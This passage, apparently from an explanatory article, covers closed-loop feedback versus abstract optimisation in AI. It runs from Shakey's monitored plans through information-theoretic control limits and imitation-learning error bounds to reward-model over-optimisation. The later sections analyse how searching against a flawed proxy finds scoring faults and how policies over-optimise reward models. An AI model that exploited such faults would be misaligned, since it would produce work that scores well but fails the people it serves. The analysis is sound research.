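# Grounding AI decisions in environmental feedback rather than abstract optimisation

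## What it means to ground a decision in feedback

An AI system grounds its decisions in environmental feedback when it acts, senses what happened and uses the result to help choose its next action. The feedback must come from the world, not from the system's own prediction of what its actions would do. Control engineers call this approach closed-loop. In an open-loop approach, the system works out its whole course of action in advance and then carries it out. The distinction matters for AI because robots and software agents act over many steps, and a mistake at an early step changes the situation at every later one.

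A simple case is Shakey, the mobile robot that SRI (then the Stanford Research Institute) worked on from 1966 through 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how the robot should handle one task, in an anticipated scenario rather than a recorded run. The robot has to bring together boxes 1 and 2, which are in its own room, and box 3, which is in the next. Its stored map has several errors. It shows boxes 1 and 2 apart when they are already side by side, omits another box that blocks the robot's route, and marks a closed door as open. The planning program, STRIPS, uses this map to derive six steps: go to box 1, push it to box 2, enter the next room, go to box 3, push it back through the door, and push it to box 2. If the robot executed this plan open-loop, without using feedback, it would fail at the first step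 by running into the unmapped box. Even without that box, the closed door would stop it later.

In the closed-loop version, the robot backs away from the collision, photographs the obstacle and adds it to the map. It sets off again, makes no contact where box 1 should be, takes another picture and corrects the box's position. Boxes 1 and 2 now turn out to be adjacent, so it skips the first push. At the closed door it calls the planner again, gets a detour through a third room, fetches box 3 and finishes. The program that manages this, PLANEX1, stores the set of conditions that the remaining steps need at each point in the plan. Before every action, it checks these sets from the end of the plan backwards until it finds one that currently holds. If the final set holds, the task is complete. If an earlier one holds, the robot executes the step that follows it, and if none does, it replans.

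A coding agent, meaning a language model that edits a program and can run commands, faces the same choice. Suppose its task is to repair a function that misreads dates. Working open-loop, it reads the bug report and the source file, writes a patch and stops. The patch assumes that the day comes before the month, but the file that calls the function passes the month first, and the agent does nothing that would reveal the mismatch. Working closed-loop, the agent has the same knowledge of programming, but it runs the failing test, reads the error, opens the calling file and changes its patch. When it reruns the tests, one that used to pass now fails, so it revises the patch again.

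### Terms

The environment is whatever the system acts on and senses, whether physical, like Shakey's rooms, or digital, like a code repository and the machine that runs it. An action changes the environment or gathers information about it. An observation is what the system senses, and it is usually partial and noisy. For example, a camera captures only one side of a box, and a test suite covers only some of the inputs that a program will receive. A policy is the rule or trained model that turns observations into actions. If *o*ₜ is the observation at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the action, an open-loop policy fixes the whole sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … from *o*₁ alone, while a closed-loop policy picks each *a*ₜ using the observations up to and including *o*ₜ.

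A reward is a number that scores what happened, either after each action or at the end of an attempt. The objective is the quantity to maximise, usually the expected total reward. Neither is the same as the outcome people want. For example, "all tests pass" is a proxy objective, a computable score used in place of "the program works", but a program can pass every test and still be broken.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems connected so that they influence each other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. By this definition, a sensor alone does not close the loop. A robot that records video of its work is still running open-loop if no later decision depends on the video.

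### Where feedback can enter

A system can use feedback to help choose its next action, to train its policy, or to check whether the task succeeded. People often don't distinguish these uses, though a system can have any of them without the others.

A system can use feedback to act, to learn or to check its work, and it can do any one of these without the other two. A thermostat only acts on feedback. It switches the furnace according to the temperature but learns nothing from the results. A language model's developers may have trained it on many programs using outcome rewards, which are signals computed from what happened in the environment, such as a passed test. If the model then writes a new program in a single pass without running it, it has learned from past feedback but has no feedback on that program to guide its decisions. A packing machine may only check, repeating the same motions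 for every carton and weighing each one at the end. The scale catches an underfilled carton only after the machine has finished filling it.

PLANEX1 combined action and checking, because its test of the final conditions was also its test of completion. It did no training. The check depended on accurate sensing, but Fikes and Nilsson (1993) concede in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the monitor did not consider that the robot's sensor readings might be wrong. This weakness is more serious when the same signal is used for action, training and checking. For example, a coding agent's test suite can guide the next edit, supply the reward in training and certify the finished work. This is efficient, but a flaw in the tests then affects all three uses, and no independent check remains to expose it.

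### Abstract optimisation

The alternative is abstract optimisation, which means searching for the action or policy that maximises a proxy objective without checking the results in the environment. A fixed plan is the simplest form. Another is search inside a learned model. For example, a robot's software might learn from past camera images to predict what a push will do, then predict the results of thousands of pushes and select the one with the best predicted result. Training against predicted human ratings is also abstract optimisation, because the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an output, rather than from people or the output's effects.

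There are good reasons to rely on a model. Predicting a push breaks nothing and takes little compute, and a reward model can score millions of outputs that people could not rate by hand. In some domains the model is exact, so feedback would add nothing. Fikes and Nilsson observe that most AI problem solving before Shakey dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where researchers could assume that an action produces the result its model describes. A chess program, for example, can compute the actual position after a move. Even an inexact model usually reflects earlier feedback, because people fitted the learned model to real pushes and the reward model to real ratings, but it doesn't include the result of the current action.

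Grounding in feedback and abstract optimisation therefore differ in degree. Systems vary in how often they observe the environment, how recent their information is and how directly it bears on the outcome. A planner that searches its model, executes one step, senses the environment and searches again is both optimising and running closed-loop.

For example, suppose a cart drives along a straight track, and each metre adds an independent random position error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation after *n* metres is √*n* cm. A cart that drives 100 m open-loop, without correcting its position, ends with a typical error of 10 cm. If the cart instead measures its position exactly after every metre and corrects it fully, the typical error stays near 1 cm however long the track, because only the error since the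 last correction remains. With a correction every 4 m, the error grows to about 2 cm before each correction, and with one every 25 m, to about 5 cm.

The benefit of feedback depends on the type of error and the accuracy of the sensor. If the wheels are slightly too large and the cart overshoots by 1 cm in every metre, the errors no longer partly cancel, and the open-loop cart finishes a metre out. Correction every metre still holds the error to 1 cm, even if nobody has identified the wheels as the cause. If the errors are random again but the cart has a poor sensor, with a typical error of 20 cm, a cart that trusts each reading completely will be about 20 cm out, twice the error of the open-loop cart. FBSwiki lists this among the drawbacks of feedback, which can carry sensor noise into a system's behaviour and, in a badly designed loop, make the system unstable. An observation can improve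 a decision only to the extent that it adds to the information the system already had.

### From float valves to behaviour-based robots

Feedback control is far older than its theory. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* begins with the float valves that regulated water clocks and oil lamps in the Greek and Arab worlds, then describes Cornelius Drebbel's early 17th-century furnace, in which a thermometer worked a valve in the flue. At the end of the 1780s, Boulton and Watt fitted its steam engines with a centrifugal governor, which sensed the engine's speed and adjusted the steam. Governors responded slowly and could set an engine "hunting", swinging above and below the right speed. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which such a loop is stable. Feedback control became a discipline during the Second World War, through work on controlling anti-aircraft guns.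 As part of that work, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that the work led Wiener to treat purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, action that shrinks the gap between the present state and a goal. The essay that followed, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, became a founding text of cybernetics.

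Most artificial intelligence research took a different approach. *Intelligence Without Reason*, a 1991 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, attributes this partly to the computers of the day, on which search was easy to program. In 1948 Alan Turing had already recommended games and cryptanalysis as problems for machines because they needed little contact with the outside world. When researchers built robots, among them Shakey, the Stanford Cart and Hilare in Toulouse, the machines sensed their surroundings, built a model, planned inside the model and then acted. Brooks objected that the planner could ignore the actual world. The robots were extremely slow even in static rooms specially prepared by their builders, and the Cart failed when shadows moved with the sun and upset its estimate of its position.

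The objection is only half right about Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson recall that they built a monitor because the state after an action often differed from the one the planner expected. Their colleague Munson argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) that a robot must monitor its plan whenever its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Shakey used feedback between actions, but its planner assumed that only the robot could change the world. Brooks's description better fits later planning research, which kept the planner's assumptions for many years. Much of that work could be done without testing them on a real robot.

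Brooks wanted robots that were situated, so that their current surroundings directly influenced what they did, and embodied, so that their actions immediately affected what they sensed. His subsumption architecture stacks simple behaviours in layers. The lowest might keep the robot from hitting things, the next make it wander, and a third send it exploring. Each layer runs all the time and reads the sensors it needs, and a higher layer can block or replace the signals of a lower one. The robot has no central model that could go out of date. Brooks argued that a complete internal model of the environment is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action, and he offered working robots as evidence. The robots demonstrate this for tasks like avoiding obstacles and getting around, but mapping a building in detail or following spoken instructions is harder for a design with so little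 memory and no symbols.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that the feedback loop doesn't have to run through a body, because software environments are also real domains and are much cheaper to experiment in. The Internet Softbot, described in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), acted through file transfer, mail and file commands and sensed through early internet lookup services such as archie and gopher. According to Etzioni, work on a softbot for the Unix operating system led researchers to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to interleave planning with execution. Shakey's builders had faced much the same problems with a physical robot. Today, a language model that calls software tools in a loop and reads their results is situated in the way Etzioni had in mind.

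### Grounding words and grounding decisions

"Grounding" has a second and better-known meaning in AI. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself when it only manipulates them according to their shapes. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He sketched a solution that starts with the senses. A system forms analogue copies of what reaches its sensors, learns the features that reliably separate, say, horses from everything that might be confused with them, and attaches the name "horse" to the resulting detector. It then combines names grounded in this way into more complex symbols.

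Harnad's argument is close to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes the two on the grounds that Searle's criticism also applies to neural networks, while Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic AI and Harnad thought it could be solved. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the concern to written language, since words on a page are as ungrounded as any other symbols.

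Whether a machine's words have meaning is a separate question from whether its decisions respond to results. Harnad mentions a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed a rule about 70 degrees, although no such rule is written inside it. It has no symbols to ground, yet feedback governs everything it does. A robot might recognise boxes and doors reliably enough to meet Harnad's standard for grounding and still execute a plan without checking the room again. When a coding agent reads an error message and changes its patch, the message has altered the decision, whether or not the agent understands the word "error".

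Both problems still require a policy to classify an observation correctly before using it, because feedback reaches the policy only as observations. Shakey had to tell a closed door from an open one before it could change its route in response.

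## Theory: how much feedback can improve a decision

Information theory sets a numerical limit on how much a sensor can help a controller, the part of a system that selects its actions. But a good sensor doesn't guarantee a good result. Research on imitation learning and on delay describes systems that observe their environment at every step and still move steadily away from the goal.

### Entropy and mutual information

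Entropy measures uncertainty about the state of a system. If the system is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A turntable that is equally likely to be in any of four positions has an entropy of 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to locate it. If its position is certain, its entropy is zero.

Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

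I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

Here H(X|C) is the average entropy of X that remains once C is known. If the turntable's positions are numbered 0 to 3, a sensor that only shows whether the position is in the pair 0 and 1 or the pair 2 and 3 supplies 1 bit and leaves 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty. Sensor errors remove a surprising amount of information. If a switch is equally likely to be on or off and a sensor misreports it one time in ten, the sensor supplies only about 0.53 bits instead of 1, because nobody can tell which readings are wrong.

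### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd used these quantities to compare open-loop and closed-loop control. Let X be the state before an action, X′ the state after it, and C the controller's setting, which determines the action. Then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side, H(X) − H(X′), is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes from the system. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove with the same set of actions, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the state therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit beyond this maximum.

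In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem by treating a closed-loop controller, once it has its reading, as an open-loop controller that faces fewer possible states. The reading cuts the average entropy from H(X) to H(X|C), and the action can remove at most ΔH_open from what remains. The final entropy is the same or higher for an onlooker who doesn't know the reading, so it is at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, which is the right side of the theorem.

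Suppose a controller can only rotate the turntable by a chosen number of quarter turns. Without a sensor, it can't reduce the uncertainty about the turntable's position, because any fixed rotation leaves all four positions equally likely. With the one-bit sensor, it can make a half turn whenever the turntable is at 2 or 3, which leaves only positions 0 and 1 possible and removes 1 bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that reads the exact position, it can always turn the turntable back to 0, which removes both bits.

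If the turntable also has a spring that returns it to position 0 from anywhere, a blind controller can remove both bits by releasing the spring every time, so the sensor provides no further benefit.

| Available actions | No sensor | One-bit sensor | Full sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Rotations and a reset to 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The difference arises because a rotation only rearranges the states, while the reset merges them. Engineers often build actions that merge states to avoid sensing. A jig forces a part into the same position however it arrives, and a coding agent can begin each run from a fresh copy of the repository instead of working out what the last run changed.

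The theorem gives an upper limit, which a controller can fall short of if it uses its information badly. If the fully informed controller turns the table forward by its position number instead of back, positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 go to 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the controller removes only 1 bit of entropy even though it has 2 bits of information.

Low entropy also doesn't mean the system has reached the right state. A controller that always leaves the turntable at position 3 removes both bits of entropy, even if its user wanted position 0. An agent that deletes every file in a repository makes the final state highly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

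The same mathematics indicates how far to trust a poor sensor. The earlier cart, typically 10 cm out after its drive, did worse when it made the full correction indicated by a sensor with a typical error of 20 cm. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller like this, with normally distributed errors. If the position has variance P and the sensor noise has variance N, full correction replaces the position error with the sensor's error. The best controller multiplies the full correction by P/(P + N), which for the cart is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. One such correction at the end of the drive reduces the typical error from 10 cm to about 9 cm. The gain is small because the reading carries only about 0.16 bits of information, all of which the controller uses.

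In a chaotic system, small differences grow at every step, so a controller needs a steady supply of information to keep its uncertainty from growing. If every available action doubles the uncertainty about the position, the controller must gain at least one bit per step. An open-loop controller cannot hold such a system in place, however accurate its initial measurement.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

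The theorem concerns a single action. Over hundreds of actions, a policy's earlier mistakes affect which states it faces later. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. The policy usually runs closed-loop, but its training data contain only states that the expert reached.

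If a policy has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 500 steps the chance is below 1%. Whether this matters depends on what happens after a mistake. A policy trained to imitate a good driver has few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because the driver stays near the middle. If the policy drifts to the edge, it meets observations unlike its training data, makes more mistakes and drifts further.

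Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let each of T steps have a cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost, and let ε be the policy's error rate in states that the expert visits. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because a longer task has more steps at which the policy can first go wrong, and the other because the first mistake can spoil every remaining step. For example, a policy with an error rate of 0.1% per step and no way to recover spoils about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, but about 19 steps of a 200-step task. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

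DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), described in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's (2010) *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, records the states the policy reaches and asks the expert for the correct action in each one. It adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data and repeats. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the learned policies visit. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

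If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with the number of steps, T. With ε at 0.1% and u at 1, the term uTε is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200. If a single wrong action can ruin the task, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game, with a person supplying the correct steering on a track from which the kart could fall. Extra laps driven by the expert didn't improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training, each about one lap long, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed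 how to get free. Policies trained on the states they reached themselves eventually learned to do so.

In DAgger, the environment determines which states the expert labels, but the expert still provides the labels. The method therefore needs an expert who can name the right action in situations they would have avoided. Expert corrections in robot training have the same requirement.

### How general is the quadratic bound?

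Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is partly a product of how people trained and analysed the policies. They trained the policy to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's actions, which is the usual way to train a language model on text. With this training, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the task, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range, the policy uses the same parameters at every step and the set of possible policies includes the expert's. If rewards instead accumulate at every step and the expert is deterministic, the reward lost relative to the expert grows linearly with the task's length, as with DAgger, but without further questions to the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance also didn't worsen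 as the task got longer.

The requirement that the learner can represent the expert's policy often fails in practice. An expert may see things that a robot's cameras miss, or a large model may be teaching a small one. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behaviour cloning's error rose strongly with task length when the learner had only partial observations, and that DAgger's rose less. Comparison with Foster and colleagues' results suggests that the mismatch between expert and learner, rather than a shortage of demonstrations, was the main cause of this growth in error.

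Imperfect experts are another problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that noise replaces the expert's action on some fraction of steps, while the learner tries to match the expert's noise-free performance. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the number it needs can then grow exponentially with task length. For example, with noise on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 is free of it. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially.

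Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models, with a stronger model as the expert. They used on-policy distillation, in which the learner generates its own answer and the expert supplies a target at each step. When the expert was noisy, this did much better than training on the expert's recorded answers, in both modular addition and mathematical reasoning problems. With a clean expert, the two approaches performed similarly.

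### Continuous actions

A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the expert exactly on most steps, but one that outputs a steering angle or a joint position is almost always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. Exponential growth is much worse than quadratic growth. If each of the policy's reactions enlarges the deviation by 10%, a slip of 0.1 mm becomes about 1.4 m after 100 steps.

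The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections would destabilise the other system. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would fail to imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that reacts only to the current state, with at most some uniform randomness, therefore risks destabilising one of them. The result assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. It doesn't rule out success with more complex policies, or with demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. But if the system can be unstable on its own, then on some tasks no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

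One remedy is to add random noise to some of the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the expert can recover from disturbances. The method does not use DAgger's repeated rounds of questions to the expert, but in a simulated running task it performed about as well as methods that do.

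Developers can also round continuous actions to a fixed set of values, which makes them more like button presses but adds a rounding error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), offline imitation cannot in general do better than an error proportional to the number of steps times the sum of the statistical and rounding errors.

### Delay

Feedback can also do harm by arriving late. Let *x*(*t*) be a cart's distance from its target, and let the cart correct a fraction *k* of that distance at each step:

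x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t).

With *k* = 1.5 the cart overshoots, but each error is half the size of the last, so it converges. Suppose the correction instead uses the position from one step earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

The table follows a cart that was on target until something knocked it 10 cm away at step 0.

| Position in cm at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
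| k = 1.5, current reading | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.63 | −0.31 | 0.16 |
| k = 1.5, reading one step old | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.25 |
| k = 0.5, reading one step old | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

With the old reading and a gain of 1.5, the cart keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. Its swings grow by an average factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, per step. By step 6, it is more than three times as far from the target as a cart that made no correction. Steam-engine governors had the same problem, known as "hunting".

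A lower gain restores stability but slows the response. The cart converges for any gain between 0 and 2 if its readings are current. The upper limit falls to 1 if the readings are one step old, to about 0.62 at two steps and to about 0.15 at ten. This is one reason a slow model is hard to use on a fast robot.

A model of the environment can make up for some of the delay. The cart can calculate its present position from the old reading and the corrections it has made since, then correct that position instead of the old one. If the model is exact and nothing else disturbs the cart, it loses only the time before the first reading arrives. It can't correct for a new knock during the delay until the sensor reports it.

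### When open-loop action is enough

A fixed plan can do as well as one that uses feedback when the model is exact and nothing disturbs the environment, or when a single available action leads from every likely state to the desired one. It can also be enough when its errors stay within the task's tolerance. A cart that drifts 10 cm over 100 m needs no position sensor if it only has to stop within a metre of its target.

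The environment may also damp errors without any feedback from the controller. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a stable system designed to be hard to imitate. They compared several learned policies with two controllers that used no feedback, one that always output zero and one that output random noise. These two made larger errors at first, but their errors didn't accumulate. Over time both did better than all the learned policies, so feedback from a badly learned policy was worse here than no feedback.

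Many robot policies take a middle course called action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them open-loop before observing again. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without the policy's corrections. While the policy isn't reacting, it cannot amplify its own errors, and the system has time to damp them. Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast low-level controller uses feedback to move the arm to each commanded position, even while the learned policy runs open-loop.

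In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of executing longer chunks of actions to the policies' poor memory. Typical robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator remembers what came before. If the demonstrator pauses before grasping a table leg, the policy learns to pause too, but two frames don't show how long it has already paused, so it may hover indefinitely. Executing a longer chunk gets the robot past the pause.

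To test this, they trained policies on four simulated tasks and changed only the expert. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate chunk length (the number of actions taken per observation). With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, policies did best at or near one action per observation, even though nothing in the tasks moved unpredictably. They then tested longer memory in a furniture-assembly task, using 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that had human-like pauses and repetitions. The best long-memory policy took a new observation after fewer than four actions and succeeded 93.2% of the time, while the best two-frame policy used chunks of six actions and succeeded 90.6% of the time. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a tight bag, extending the memory from two frames to eight reduced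 the best chunk length from eight actions to two.

The two explanations are compatible. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four, as expected if errors compound. With 200 or more, that effect was small. They made this comparison only on the furniture task, so the relative importance of the two explanations may differ on other tasks. Under both explanations, chunking compensates for a weakness in the policy, so the results are not a reason to avoid feedback once a policy can use it well.

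### What the theorems assume

The basic Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers one round of sensing and acting. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for repeated actions, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) cites an extension by Delvenne and Sandberg from entropy to more general cost functions. Even with these extensions, someone must specify the possible states, their probabilities and the effect of every action. Nobody has all of this for a kitchen or a large code repository, so an engineer can rarely calculate how many bits a camera or a test suite contributes.

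How much feedback can improve a decision can depend on assumptions about noise. The cart's best gain of 0.2 depends on knowing that the sensor is typically wrong by 20 cm and that its errors average out to zero. If the sensor always reads 20 cm too far to the left, the formula no longer applies. In imitation learning, Foster and colleagues found that task length need not matter, while Sriraman and colleagues found that error grows exponentially under a slightly different assumption about the expert's quality. Lower bounds also describe the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that tasks with exponential error exist, but did not establish how many real robot tasks resemble them.

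The proofs also assume that the environment's rules, which the learner may not know, stay the same between training and use. But a robot's gripper wears down, and a software library's behaviour changes after an update. When the rules change, a policy loses its guarantee until someone collects fresh data.

These results also assume a fixed goal. The imitation results measure how far a policy falls short of the expert, so a perfect score means only that the policy does as well as the expert did. If the expert pursued the wrong outcome, or the user changes their mind halfway through, the guarantee still holds even though the result is wrong.

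## Theory and measurement: optimising a proxy objective

When a system scores many options imperfectly and picks the one with the highest score, it tends to pick one whose score is too high. This happens even if the scores are right on average, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. If the scoring also has flaws that only unusual options trigger, searching longer can lead the system to pick a worse option.

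### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of each alternative and rank them. The top-ranked alternative is usually there partly because it is good and partly because its estimate erred in its favour. Anyone who takes that estimate at face value should therefore expect the actual value to fall short of it.

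Suppose three alternatives have the same true value and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such alternatives, the average excess is about 2. It is smaller when the true values differ, because the errors then determine the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, put it at 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

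Suppose 100 plans have true values and independent estimation errors that both follow a standard normal distribution. The estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 3.5. Only half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between plans, so that plan's true value is on average only half its estimate, or about 1.8.

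One correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average by the factor V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the errors. The same factor determined how much weight the cart gave its position sensor. Here it is 0.5, which corrects the estimate of 3.5 to 1.8. But if all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan and only predicts a lower value for it. Shrinkage changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6 and now ranks higher.

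Tests in the environment can improve the planner's choice as well as its forecast. For example, the planner can test the ten plans with the highest estimates and choose the one with the best result.

| Procedure | Score of the chosen plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimates | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Test the top ten, with a test error of 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Test the top ten exactly | 2.4 | 2.4 |
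| Test all 100 exactly | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ten exact tests remove the disappointment and provide most of the gain that 100 would. Even the inexact tests reduce the disappointment from about 1.8 to 0.4. The estimates are still useful because the planner can use them to choose which ten plans to test.

### When more search lowers the true value

The curse doesn't by itself make a longer search harmful. With 10,000 plans instead of 100, the best estimate rises to about 5.4 and the chosen plan's average true value rises to about 2.7, so the search finds a better plan on average even though the disappointment is larger.

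The result is different if the score has a rare, serious flaw. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program and scores 10, although its true value is −5. The other plans are as before.

| Plans searched | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a faulty plan | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| Average score of the chosen plan | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Average true value | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −2.3 |

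The score keeps improving as more plans are searched, but the true value peaks at around 30 plans and then collapses. A spot check of 100 random plans has only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers the fault, whereas a search over thousands of plans is almost certain to find it.

Both patterns are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls the failure "regressional" when a search selects partly for random error, and "extremal" when the search leaves the range where the score is reliable. As an example of extremal failure, the paper describes a hypothetical reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better. A policy trained against this reward model could keep lengthening its answers well past the point where extra length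 helps.

### Measuring the over-optimisation of reward models

A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and marks the better one. Researchers would need people to rate many answers at every stage to find out how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before quality drops. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

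They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained on the proxy's scores. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm.

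With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend partly on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the gold score peaked when choosing the best of 19 answers, choosing the best of about 8,100 would erase the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction in a new experiment with *n* up to 60,000.

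Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, because it started from a higher score, but it over-optimised by about the same amount. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a policy near its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

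Gao and colleagues also calculated that if developers divide the same total distance into *k* equal stages and use fresh feedback to train a new reward model before each, the gold score should rise by an extra β*d* log *k*. With α = 2, β = 1 and *d* = 10, a single run would end at a gold score of −3, worse than the starting point, while five stages would end at about 13. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and they did not test it. They interpret the result to mean that retraining prevents the policy from drifting beyond the reward model's reliable range but does not reduce ordinary random error.

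The gold model makes these curves possible but also limits what they can establish. Its judgments are consistent, while people can prefer an answer that only looks right. The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, not any gap between those labels and the outcome people want.

### How much search can the data support?

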